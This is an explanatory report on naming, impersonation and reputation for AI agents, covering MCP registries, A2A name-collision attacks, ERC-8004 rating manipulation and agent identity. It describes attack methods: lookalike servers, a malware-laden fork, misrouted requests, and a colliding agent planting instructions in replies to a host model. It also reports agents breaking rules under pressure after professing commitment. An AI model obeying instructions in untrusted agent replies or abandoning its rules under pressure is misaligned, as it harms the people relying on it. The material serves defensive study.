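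*ANS* (Bladel, 2026), a GoDaddy presentation to domain companies, describes a family that pays an agent to book a vacation, then finds no tickets at the airport, no money in the account and no trace of the agent. ANS would help them a little, because its log would still hold the agent's domain and certificates after the agent vanished. But unless the operator had chosen to prove its organisation's identity, the family would know only the domain name and could complain only to the registrar.

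### Agent Cards

The developer of an A2A agent usually publishes its Agent Card at the agent's own web address. *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the protocol requires a human-readable name on the card but not a unique one, so two unrelated agents can both be called "payments". The card also has no permanent identifier. The protocol mentions curated registries as a way to find agents but leaves the rules to whoever runs them.

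| System | Proof required | Proof optional | Unique? | Expires? | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain | None | Full name only | No | No procedure for brand owners |
| ANS, 2025 design | Identity of the legal entity | Certificates of audit or compliance | Only if a future authority manages the words | Yes | Left to that authority |
| ANS, 2026 revision | Control of a domain | Organisation or legal entity | Identifier yes, display name no | Yes | Left to future work |
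| GoDaddy's ANS registry | Control of a domain, or a GoDaddy account | Organisation | Identifier yes, display name no | Certificates need renewal | Existing domain rules |
| A2A Agent Card | None for the name | A fingerprint of the card in the ANS log | No | No | Left to each directory or user |

### What ZeroFox counted

In mid-2026, the security company ZeroFox scanned public directories of agents and MCP servers and found about 223,000 names, according to Lowe's *The AI Agent Attack Surface Is Growing*. About 174,000 came from ANS, 33,000 from a directory called Glama and nearly 16,000 from the official MCP registry. Because the total is the sum of these counts, a server listed in two directories under different names may be counted twice. ANS grew from about 95,000 agents to 150,000 over three weeks in June.

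About 94% of the ANS agents, or 163,500, had addresses under one domain, helpagent.club, which appears to be a free domain that GoDaddy provides for customers' agents. Another 5% were under agenthost.club. Together the two domains held 99.5%, leaving roughly 870 agents elsewhere. The count therefore mainly reflects how easily GoDaddy's customers can create an agent, and is a poor guide to how many organisations have adopted ANS. Registering 163,500 ordinary domain names at $15 each would cost about $2.5 million a year.

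Lowe describes one agent on helpagent.club that claimed to provide customer support for Zelle, an American payment network. It offered to look up orders and fix account problems, and its display name was a personal iCloud email address. Other listings on the domain used the names of Microsoft, DHL, the US Postal Service and the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency. The scans found exact matches for the banks Citibank and U.S. Bank and the payment company Cash App.

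The required domain check does not stop such a listing. Each agent on the free domain gets an address made of the word "support", a long random string and helpagent.club. If the domain belongs to GoDaddy, the check succeeds for every agent on it, whoever the customer is. The certificate matches the address, and the log accurately records the registration. Names on the MCP registry contain the publisher's GitHub account or domain, but the random string in these addresses doesn't identify anyone.

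The free domain also means that the UDRP doesn't cover these listings. Bladel's presentation describes ANS as subject to existing governance, including ICANN's, but a UDRP complaint requires a domain name that resembles the trademark, and helpagent.club doesn't resemble Zelle. The trademark appears only in text attached to the listing, so Zelle would have to ask GoDaddy to remove it.

Lowe does not report how many of the 174,000 agents used a brand's name without permission, or whether any of them defrauded anyone. The examples show that impersonation was possible and that people were trying it, but not how common it was. ZeroFox sells brand protection, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Some listings may be tests by customers who never meant to mislead anyone, though an agent that offers to fix Zelle account problems under a private email address is harder to explain as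 a test.

Lowe also argues that the danger is greater when software makes the choice. A person might be put off by the iCloud address, but a purchasing agent might check only that the listing exists and has a valid certificate.

### Brand names on MCP servers

Typosquatting needs people who get names wrong and registries where a stranger can publish under the resulting name. UpGuard (2026), another security company, looked for both. To find such mistakes, it collected 18,000 settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. The files list the MCP servers each copy of the agent may use. Many server names appeared in several slightly different forms. Most differed only in capitalization, others in punctuation, and a few contained typing errors.

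Misspelled server names in settings files are weaker evidence of wrong installations than they appear, because a Claude Code user can give a connected server any local label. UpGuard did not say how many of the names were typing errors and reported no wrong installations, but its follow-up post (UpGuard, 2026) described the files as proof that developers were already installing mistyped servers.

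The variation in capital letters points to a problem for registries. If a registry treats HubSpot and hubspot as different names, a stranger can register whichever one the company did not take. If an application ignores capitalization but the registry does not, the application may confuse two servers with different owners. npm faced the same choice and stopped allowing capital letters in new names.

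UpGuard took 43 brand names, such as GitHub and Tableau, from servers with a verified publisher and searched for the same words among unverified servers. It found 3 to 15 matching unverified servers for every official one. The matching servers made up 10% to 16% of all servers in the registries it studied.

UpGuard's test counts any server with a brand's name in it as a lookalike. A volunteer's tool for searching GitHub will naturally have "GitHub" in its name, and such tools are common in most package registries. The share therefore measures how many listings a user could mistake for official ones, not how many were meant to deceive. The two results are also hard to reconcile. If 10% of the 17,000 servers on MCP.so, the largest registry, were lookalikes, there would be 1,700 of them, or about 40 for each of the 43 brands. With no more than 15 lookalikes per official server, the brands would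 need over a hundred official servers between them.

On Smithery, a marketplace that also hosts its users' servers, UpGuard found nine servers for the sales software HubSpot. All nine were receiving requests, but HubSpot had made only one of the servers. The most popular GitHub server on Smithery ran code from the account of a user called GigaChatTester, not GitHub's own code. GigaChatTester may be honest, but anyone who stole that account's password could change what thousands of developers' agents were running.

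### Labels that look official

A server can appear official simply by using the word in its name. Lowe noticed some servers in the MCP registry with "official" or "verified" in their names. In April 2026, according to UpGuard, the registry had no field marking servers as verified, so users had nothing to check the claim against. MCP.so labels some servers "official" without clear criteria. Smithery gives its own "official" badge to verified vendors, and 8% of the 847 servers that UpGuard sampled had it.

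"Verified" can therefore mean that the vendor made the server, that somebody controls a domain, or that the publisher added the word itself. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* reports that Groundmark, a rival naming proposal from the former head of the registrar Tucows, addresses this by requiring identity services to confirm who operates an agent and to publish how they checked.

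An impersonator can also publish under someone else's scope, as happened with the 23 plugins in ClawHub's official scopes. Unlike npm, ClawHub evidently had not restricted each scope to the account that owned it. Using the real scope is more convincing than misspelling it because the user sees exactly the text that a genuine plugin would have. ClawHub's malware scans would not protect users from a clean plugin whose owner later adds harmful instructions.

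The most elaborate case involved a faked community. UpGuard's follow-up post describes how a criminal group called SmartLoader copied an MCP server for the Oura Ring, a device that tracks sleep and health. An engineer at OpenAI had written the original. According to the security company Straiker, which published the findings in February 2026, the group:

- created five GitHub accounts with invented developer profiles;
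- had the accounts copy one another's projects for three months, so that they looked like an active group of contributors;
- published a version of the server with hidden malware;
- submitted it to a public MCP registry, where it appeared among the genuine listings.

The malware stole saved passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys. The five accounts were Sybil identities, and all of them would have passed a rule requiring a real GitHub account. Creating them took patience more than money, since a three-month-old account with a history of activity passes the checks people usually make. UpGuard points out that the contributor list left out the author of the original server, whose name an ordinary GitHub fork would have kept.

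UpGuard advises companies to check how old the publisher's account is and whether it has done other work, and to ignore counts of stars, copies and downloads. Ignoring stars and downloads is sound advice, but SmartLoader's three months of preparation suggest that an account's age is only slightly harder to fake.

### When a display name decides where a request goes

These cases depend on a person or an agent choosing the wrong listing, but Kumar studied a flaw that sends a request to the wrong agent even though the user asked for the right one.

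Suppose a company's main program, the host, works with two outside agents. Agent A handles payments, and its card names it "payments". Agent B translates documents. The host reads both cards and lists its connections by the names on them. B's operator then changes the name on B's card to "payments". When the host next reads the cards, it has two entries with the same name and keeps one of them without asking anyone. If it keeps B's, the instruction "send this invoice to payments" goes to the translation agent.

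B can impersonate A without stealing its password or forging its certificate if five conditions hold. The host must already have admitted B, B must control the name on its own card, and B must win when the two names collide. Something must then use the name to choose a connection, and the host must trust A with information or decisions that it would not trust to B. An outsider cannot carry out the attack, but nearly anyone can meet the first condition in a marketplace that admits thousands of agents.

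Kumar tested seven open-source programs from six organisations. In each test, Kumar set up two artificial agents with the same name, requested the trusted one and recorded where the request went.

| Program | What the card's name became | Which duplicate the program used |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Python | Local name of the agent | The first, after a warning |
| Google ADK, TypeScript | Local name of the agent | The first |
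| UiPath LangChain | Name of a tool | The last |
| BeeAI Framework | Name of a tool for handing over work | The first |
| Mozilla Any-Agent | Name of a tool | The last |
| AutoDev | Entry in a list of connections | The last |
| Solace Agent Mesh | Address of a message queue | Both share one address |

In the first six, the request went to the wrong agent and the right one received nothing. Solace passes messages through a central broker, and depending on the broker's settings, the impostor can intercept the request, wait as a backup or only block delivery.

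Three of the programs turn each outside agent into a tool that a language model can call. Any-Agent, for example, names the tool by putting "call_" in front of the name on the agent's card, so two agents with the same name collide. Causing such a collision deliberately is a form of tool squatting, which means giving a tool the name of a trusted one so that an agent calls the wrong tool. Even if the model chooses the right name, it may reach the impostor, because the program has already replaced the tool behind that name.

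Google's TypeScript version simplifies names before comparing them, so two cards whose names look different to a person can collide.

Kumar also tested whether the impostor gained more than the misdirected request. A's login credentials did not reach B in any of the tested connections, and B never gained direct use of A's tools. In most cases the collision replaced A's entire connection, including its settings, with B's. Solace, however, attaches information about the caller to each request, which can include access tokens if the company has put them there. In UiPath and BeeAI, B's reply went to a model that could also use the host's private tools, so B could include instructions to that model in its reply. Kumar used a scripted model that always obeyed, so the test shows that this attack is possible but not how often a real model would follow the instructions.

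A misdirected request can do damage even if it contains no credentials. It may expose a contract, a customer's details or the earlier conversation to the impostor. The impostor can also send a false reply with new bank details, which the host would take to be A's answer.

Kumar selected programs that had the flaw, so the six misdirected programs do not show how common it is among A2A software. The Google results apply only when a developer uses a helper for Google's agent registry, which takes the agent's local name from its card. A developer who connects an agent directly in Google's software chooses that name. Kumar did not show that an outsider could get a card into a company's registry.

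The flaw has probably spread through copying. At least six places in A2A's own sample code stored connections under the card's name. A GitHub search for the same line of code returned 100 files, the search's limit, in 83 projects. Many were tutorials and copies of the samples, so the number does not measure how many working systems are at risk.

Seven other designs avoided the problem:

- Microsoft's Semantic Kernel for .NET, its Agent Framework for Python and the Strands Agents SDK for TypeScript refuse a duplicate name.
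- Google's ADK for Java and for Go has the developer name each remote agent, and rejects duplicates.
- python-a2a adds a suffix to the second name.
- Agno chooses connections by an identifier that the host's operator sets.

The suffix is the weakest of these, because an agent's final name can depend on the order in which the host loads the cards. Google's software was safe in Java and Go but not in Python and TypeScript, so implementations of the protocol can avoid the mistake. Kumar still partly blames the protocol for not providing a permanent identifier, and recommends that hosts choose connections by an identifier tied to where the card came from and use names only for display.

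The names that developers choose in the Java and Go designs resemble the private nicknames that Wilcox-O'Hearn recommended in 2001. Such nicknames work well for a company with ten suppliers, but don't help an agent looking for a supplier it has never used.

### Open and curated registries

For finding new agents and servers, somebody has to decide what to list. UpGuard compared four registries of MCP servers in April 2026.

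| Registry | Servers | Who gets listed |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP Registry | 57 | Established service providers only |
| Official MCP Registry | About 1,000 | Anyone with a GitHub account or domain |
| Smithery | Over 3,500 | Anyone, with a badge for verified vendors |
| MCP.so | Over 17,000 | Anyone |

The official registry's size is uncertain. Lowe counted nearly 16,000 entries there, about sixteen times the count from a few months earlier. Either the registry grew that much or the two companies counted different things, such as servers in one case and every published version in the other.

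GitHub's registry listed 57 servers, and MCP.so is about 300 times as large. An impersonator has little chance of getting into such a short list, but the list is also unlikely to include an unusual tool that a developer needs. It leaves out many genuine vendors too. If UpGuard's sample of Smithery was representative, about 280 of Smithery's 3,500 servers (8%) came from verified vendors, nearly five times as many as GitHub listed. Developers of good but little-known servers are even worse off, because a curated list gives newcomers no way to earn a place through honest work.

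Curation also gives one operator the power that the designers of blockchain names wanted nobody to have. Anthropic says the terms of its MCP server directory let it leave out any server, or remove one at any time for any reason. This lets it remove an impersonator quickly, but it also leaves a developer with no more protection than Koçulu had when npm gave away the name kik.

The official MCP registry is meant to combine the two approaches. It accepts nearly everything, and marketplaces are expected to copy its list, select from it and add their own ratings. The Model Context Protocol documentation directs applications to those marketplaces instead of the registry itself. This could work well if the marketplaces were selective, but the largest one in UpGuard's comparison had no moderation. UpGuard believes that developers search the big sites first because the tools they need are there. It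 gives no figures, but the traffic to all nine HubSpot servers is consistent with that explanation.

An open registry can stop the crudest impersonation without reviewing every listing. ZeroFox found the bank and agency listings by searching for exact names, and a registry could run the same search on each new submission. It could hold any listing whose display name exactly matches that of a bank, payment company or government agency until the applicant proves control of the organisation's known domain. Volunteers could still write "works with Zelle" in a description. This rule would affect far fewer honest developers than a ban on every server containing a brand name, which on UpGuard's figures would block 10% to 16% of all listings.

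The rule would not catch a display name like "Zelle Help Desk". Checking such names takes human judgement, and the official registry's maintainers say they have little time for moderation. GoDaddy is better placed to check them, since it already has an account for every customer who puts an agent on its free domain.

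## Reputation scores for agents on Ethereum, 2026

Most agent registries check who controls a name but not how the agent behaves. ERC-8004, a standard that went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, also lets customers rate agents publicly. Singh (2026) lists the standard's authors as working for MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. The same contracts launched a few days later on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, two other blockchains that run Ethereum-style programs.

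### The three registries

An operator registers an agent with the identity registry, a smart contract that issues an NFT with the next free number. The token holds a link to a registration file stored elsewhere, which gives the agent's name, a description and ways to reach it, such as an A2A Agent Card, an MCP server or an ENS name. Nobody can squat on a number, but an operator can enter any name in the file. The operator can also leave the link blank.

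The holder can sell the agent's token, as with a .eth name. The contract then clears the agent's payment address, and the new owner must prove control of a wallet before setting it as the new address. This avoids a problem with ENS names, where payments meant for the old owner can go to the new one. The ratings stay with the token, though, and in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that an agent may perform differently after a sale.

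In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) counted 1,961 transfers among the first 10,000 agents. Many were probably not sales, because platforms register agents in bulk and hand the tokens to users. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues found that an account linked to the platform Nookplot had passed on 6,909 of the 6,975 tokens it received on Base.

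Any account can rate an agent in the reputation registry, but the contract rejects ratings from the agent's owner and authorised operators. A rating stores a number, which can be negative or as large as 10^38, and two free-form tags, such as "uptime" or "quality". The rater can attach a link to a file with evidence. Raters can revoke their ratings and anyone can post a reply, for example to show a refund, but all of these records stay public. A program can get an agent's average rating from the contract, but it has to list the raters to include.

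Earlier drafts were stricter than the live contracts. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent that accepted a task to authorise the client to rate it. A later 2025 draft on Ethereum's standards site kept the authorisation requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The live contracts have neither rule. Requiring authorisation would have stopped competitors from posting bad ratings, but it would also have let agents refuse authorisation to customers who seemed likely to complain. It would not have stopped operators from authorising their own extra accounts, as the later draft acknowledged.

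The validation registry is for independent checks. The agent's operator picks a validator and posts a link to the job's inputs and outputs. The validator checks the job, for example by rerunning it with money at stake or by verifying a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the right program, and posts a result from 0 to 100. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of this registry on the three chains by 13 May 2026, so ratings were the only evidence of conduct that the standard offered.

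### What people registered

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to that date.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents registered | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |

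Of the 173,473 agents, about 12,200 (7%) had a valid file that listed at least one service. The study's summary calls these services live, but the test only checked that a file listed them, so the share that would answer a request may be lower. The validity test may also be too strict, because it required the exact type label from the standard, and a quarter of Base agents had a readable file that lacked that label.

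Many registrations came from templates. One description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", is shared by 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC. On Ethereum, Liu found that operators registered the first 10,000 agents in under eight hours and that ten wallets held just over half of them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little activity.

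The registry has kept growing. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 agents on 26 chains on 3 August, 238,206 of them on BSC, and 527,270 ratings, 79% of them on Base. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agents by October. The August data came from a public summary service, which probably explains why Jin and colleagues report fewer agents on Ethereum and Base than Xiong and colleagues found in May. Jin and colleagues did not test how many agents worked, but they checked 605 wallets linked to a sample of agents that list an MCP server and found that 445 had sent at least one transaction in 2026.

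### Ratings without customers

Raters rarely attach evidence. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) read 219 rating files for *SoK*, their survey of systems for hiring and paying agents. Two of the files cited a successful payment, and none identified a task.

Raters could have paid without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent USDC, a digital dollar, by the type of transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The test counted payments to anyone, so that 6.2% could include raters who never paid the agent they rated. It also misses customers who paid from another wallet or in another currency, and those who used free agents.

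One account wrote 645 of the 980 ratings that Liu collected. It tagged almost all of its ratings "liveness" or "trust", which suggests that it is an automated monitor checking whether agents respond, not a customer. These ratings are useful, but they don't tell a buyer whether an agent does good work.

Raters also use different scales. On Base, 764 values exceed 100, and 730 of those report revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, some raters use the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100. An agent with nine ratings of 80 and one revenue report of $1,600 has an overall average of 232, which is meaningless even though nobody attacked the score.

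### Moving an average

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and someone wants the average to be *t*. If values are unlimited, one extra rating is enough, and its value must be

$$v = (n+1)\,t - n\,m$$

An agent with 10 ratings averaging 80 therefore reaches 90 with a single rating of 11 × 90 − 10 × 80 = 190. If the registry limited values to 100, the number of top ratings needed would be

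$$k = \frac{n\,(t-m)}{100-t}$$

which is 10 × 10 / 10 = 10. On Base, where a rating costs a median of $0.0027 in transaction fees, ten cost less than three cents. On Ethereum, at $0.055 each, they cost 55 cents.

The same method can ruin a competitor's score. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring the average to zero. The victim could undo the damage by submitting an equally large positive rating from a spare account, so the score depends on who submitted the latest extreme rating.

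Most agents have so few ratings that a limit of 100 would hardly protect them. Xiong and colleagues found that, among ratings that appear to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each chain needs only one more top rating to reach 90, and 68% to 88% of agents need five or fewer.

The study compares these costs with what agents earn. Agents on Base with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the price of a rating. But 70 cents gives little reason to steal, and the study did not look for customers who lost money because of a false score. The danger is that software might later make larger payments based on the same scores.

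### Reviewers with the same first funder

A new wallet needs the blockchain's own currency before it can pay fees, and the ledger shows who sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding back through earlier wallets to a common source. They treated reviewers with the same source as one coordinated group, and merged groups on different chains if their sources had the same address.

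| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Of these, left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

This rule could link strangers' wallets. People who withdraw ether from an exchange to new wallets all receive their first funds from the exchange's addresses. Exchanges commonly run these as ordinary accounts, and the rule excludes only funding from smart contracts. Tracing the money back through several wallets makes the problem worse, because it also links everyone those customers later funded. Shared Coinbase addresses weakened the studies of mistaken ENS payments in the same way. A platform that pays its new users' first fees would also look like a Sybil operator.

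On BSC, 20 reviewers linked by one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, or 74% of all ratings on the chain. Almost three quarters of these ratings were exactly 70, and the group posted 6,295 of them in its busiest 24 hours. This suggests coordination even if the funder is an exchange wallet, because unrelated customers of the same exchange would not behave this way.

The published cases for the other chains are smaller. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100. On Base, an operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets then stopped transacting. The main rule ignores this group because the money came from a contract, so careful operators can escape the rule, though it may catch ordinary exchange customers.

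Ratings that cite a payment raise further doubt about the Base figure. Reviewers flagged by the rule wrote 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared payment is weak evidence because nobody verifies it. Yet 669 of these ratings contain an x402 payment code, and 668 of those codes match real payments into the escrow account of one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. Some operators may have paid themselves or copied other people's codes. The rule may also have flagged paying customers who happened to share a funder. Rerunning the rule without known exchange addresses would help settle this.

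Removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score of agents that still had ratings by 11 points on Ethereum, but raised it by 9.1 on BSC and 0.2 on Base. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings look like deliberate boosting, especially for agents that list a service, whose median score fell by 15.9 points. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents have no registration file, so there was nothing to hire. Automated accounts that rate every agent number in turn would explain this better than boosting.

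### "Never meant as a trust signal"

The standard's designers can reply that nobody should read the raw average as a measure of trust. The specification warns about Sybil ratings and requires callers to choose which raters to include. The later 2025 draft says that its contribution is to make ratings public in a common format, and that others are expected to build reputation systems for the raters. Xiong and colleagues accept that the openness is intentional, but note that those reputation systems did not yet exist.

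Some developers filter the ratings. QuickNode, which runs an explorer for the registry, counts only unrevoked ratings between 0 and 100 whose tags are on its own list. This would discard the rating of 190 but accept ten ratings of 100. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) goes further by relying on approved raters and ignoring, or giving less weight to, feedback that does not follow its format.

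Others use the average without filtering the ratings. HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal): ERC-8004 Feedback Summary (Informative)* describes how to copy an agent's average and number of ratings into another system. Monad, a blockchain company, tells developers that the standard gives agents "verifiable track records", and sample code in its guide calculates a trust score from plain averages. The designers can't control what others build, but the contract provides a ready-made average without a filter.

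Choosing raters also assumes that the reader already knows which ones are honest, and the registry doesn't record who is behind them.

### Tying ratings to payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring each rating to cite a verifiable payment or task, or at least counting ratings without such evidence separately. Sun and colleagues still listed ERC-8004 as a draft in October 2026, so such a rule could still be added.

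Requiring payment for a rating makes fakes less expensive than it seems, because an operator who pays one account from another gets the money back. Jin and colleagues found that the average x402 payment on Base was $0.055, across 11.6 million payments in 30 days. An operator could make a convincing payment of that size and lose only the fees. The cost becomes serious if ratings are weighted by the money paid and a third party keeps some of it. If a marketplace keeps 5%, for example, $1,000 of fake business costs $50.

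The contract would also have to identify which agent received a payment. Several agents can share one wallet, and the Agent Commerce Protocol pays agents at addresses that don't match the wallets they declare under ERC-8004. A strict rule would therefore reject many genuine customers unless the marketplaces changed how they record payments.

Even a verified payment doesn't establish that the work was good, because an escrow can correctly release money on the approval of an evaluator who never checked the result. Sun and colleagues examined whether 12 systems and standards for hiring and paying agents ensure that accepted work meets the agreed requirements. Seven did so partially, often by relying on an extra trusted party, and five didn't do so at all.

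### Medians and limits per reviewer

The team also suggests replacing the average with a median, restricting values to a fixed range, and limiting each reviewer's influence. The table shows how many fake ratings an attacker would need against an agent with ten identical honest ratings.

| Method | Raise 80 to 90 | Raise 50 to 90 | Lower 80 to 70 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no limits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
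| Average, values from 0 to 100 | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Median, values from 0 to 100 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

The median protects well against a few hostile ratings. It is worse than a limited average at keeping a poor agent from looking excellent, because fake ratings control it completely once they outnumber the honest ones. Even the hardest case, 40 ratings, costs about 11 cents on Base and $2.20 on Ethereum.

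A limit per reviewer would deal with cases like the Base reviewer who rated one agent 1,181 times, but it would not affect the 80 Base wallets that rated each of their ten agents once. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose limits per funder as well. If the funder is an exchange, thousands of customers would have to share one person's influence, while an operator could avoid the limit by withdrawing from several exchanges. Proof of identity would avoid both problems, but an authority would have to check each reviewer.

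Operators can also register the same agent on another chain, where it starts with no ratings. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would give each agent one identity and one combined score across chains. Xiong and colleagues found no relation between the BSC and Base scores of 159 agents rated on both chains. Until each chain's ratings improve, a combined score would spread false ratings from the worst chain to the rest.

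### Bonds

A bond makes cheating expensive even when a new identity is free. If an agent's operator locks up an amount *B* and a cheated customer can prove the case with probability *p*, cheating is unprofitable once *pB* exceeds the gain. Fake ratings are so cheap that losing a reputation deters little, so the bond has to provide nearly all the deterrence. An agent that takes $1,000 in advance would need a bond of $1,000 if every fraud came to light, and $2,000 if customers could prove only half of them. With a $2,000 bond for each job, an honest operator doing ten jobs at once would have $20,000 locked up.

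*Tempting the Agent* presents an economic model in which a good reputation both deters cheating and makes it more tempting. A better and longer record attracts more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also puts more of its customers' money within reach at any moment. A bond tied to the value of current work grows along with the temptation, but it also makes honest operation more expensive, which in the model can change how much effort an honest agent puts into quality.

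Xiong and colleagues suggest that raters also post bonds, which they would forfeit if somebody successfully disputes a rating. Ordinary customers may not want to lock up money to leave a review, while an operator boosting its own agent has more reason to. Disputes could go to an online arbitration service such as Kleros, which chooses jurors in proportion to the money they stake. Sun and colleagues note that splitting a stake among many accounts gains nothing. Stake weighting defeats Sybil identities by giving more influence to people with more money.

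Disputes over work that a computer can recheck don't need a jury. A developer in the *ERC-8004* forum thread described an adapter that uses a proof to settle challenges to a computation, then writes the outcome to both the validation and reputation registries. This could work for calculations but not for legal advice, which a computer can't recheck in the same way.

### AgentValve and trust networks

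Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve limits how much money is at risk instead of producing a score. It builds a network in which each link records how much one agent trusts another, as an amount of money. A payment then goes through these steps:

1. A program outside the blockchain looks for chains of links from buyer to seller with enough unused trust to cover the price.
2. A smart contract checks the chains, makes the payment and reserves that amount on every link it used.
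3. If the buyer reports a good or neutral result, the contract releases the reserved amounts. A bad report uses them up permanently.

Suppose honest agents have only two links to an attacker's accounts, each worth $10. Max-flow scores, including Anduin's, limit each fake seller to $20, however many fake accounts the attacker creates. With AgentValve, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk across all fake sellers, because the first payment takes up trust that the second would need.

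An attacker could instead pose as a buyer and leave false complaints to destroy the trust between honest agents. But to get into the network, the attacker must first pay honest sellers and be satisfied with the result. If chains of trust can have at most four links, the attacker can destroy at most $300 of trust for every $100 it pays honest sellers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with up to 10,000 simulated Sybil accounts, and losses stayed within the limit. This confirms that the program implements the mathematics correctly, but it doesn't show that real buyers would set sensible amounts of trust. Processing a typical payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum, while the average x402 payment is $0.055, so the safeguard makes more sense for larger purchases.

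The network also has to start from a set of accounts, called trust roots, that its designers assume are honest. Somebody has to choose these accounts, and a new seller pays one of them a fee to get its first link.

A separate proposal on Ethereum's standards site would let agents with ENS names publish signed endorsements of one another. An agent could also refuse to rely on another agent, even one its contacts endorse. Both designs depend on agents having real relationships to record. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that ordinary wallets write most ERC-8004 ratings and that agents rarely rate each other, so neither network could start from the existing ratings alone.

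## Persistent and disposable identifiers for agents, 2024 to 2026

An agent's Ethereum token and its ratings can pass to a new owner, who can change everything else about the agent. If they do, the registry number no longer identifies the agent that earned the ratings. Designers of agent identity systems have to decide what an identifier should stay attached to and whether it should be permanent.

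### What an identifier can stand for

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate four things that people tend to run together.

| What the identifier stands for | Typical form | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A hash of the trained weights | Until the developer retrains the model |
| A configured agent, meaning a model with its instructions, persona and tools | An Agent Card or a hash of the instructions | One session or task |
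| A running process | A certificate for one program on one machine | Until the process stops |
| Delegated authority | A signed permission from a person or company | As long as the permission |

An identifier can also lead to the people and companies involved. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed linking an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that deploys it. These are often different parties. A small firm might use an agent that a software company deploys using a third company's model.

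None of these identifiers can replace the others. Two firms that run the same weights with opposite instructions have the same model identifier. A process certificate shows that the program at the other end of a connection is trusted, but not what it will do next. A signed permission shows who sent the agent, but not whether the agent does good work.

### One name, several agents

Suppose a company registers an agent called invoice-checker, and 200 customers give it an average of 96 out of 100. The company then switches to a cheaper model, rewrites the instructions so that the agent favours suppliers who pay a commission, and sells the agent's token to a stranger. The agent keeps its name, ID number and average of 96 through all three changes. If the next 24 customers each give it 40, its average falls only to 90, because (200 × 96 + 24 × 40) / 224 = 90.

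In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only an agent's model changes. They gave three open models the same persona, rules and invented memories of resisting pressure. The agents then faced 96 multiple-choice workplace scenarios and were challenged on each choice. The experiment had 5,760 runs across all conditions.

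Gemma 4 chose a compliant option after the challenge in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. Restarting the same model changed its result by less than one percentage point. Moving an agent from Gemma to GLM would more than double the share of runs in which it broke the rules, from 2.9% to 6.2%. Asking the agents would not have revealed this difference, because in every run they first declared a strong commitment to the rules.

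Swapping DeepSeek for GLM made no significant difference. The gap between Gemma and DeepSeek is uncertain, because the lower bound of its confidence interval is only 0.1 points and the team didn't correct for making many comparisons. The persona and memories measurably helped only Gemma, which complied in 91.2% of runs without them. Adding an instruction that told the agent its values had survived a change of infrastructure had no measurable effect on any model.

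Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent as its identity record, memory and code, and treat the model and server as replaceable. Their agent Enoch kept its records and task numbers when they moved it to another machine and from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude. They do not claim that it behaved the same way afterwards, and the compliance results are a good reason for that caution.

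Zhao and Zhao point out that copying an agent's files to a second server produces two agents with one identifier. In their scheme, the old copy gives up its authority before the new one starts, and services that follow the scheme reject anything the old copy sends. But a malicious copy with its own working passwords can ignore the scheme.

A stricter design would make the swap impossible. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) proposes deriving a neural network's weights from the agent's private key and having the Solana blockchain check the match at every step. An operator who wanted a better model would presumably need a new identity with no record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a milder approach, in which developers announce material changes to a model and the agent then goes through its checks again.

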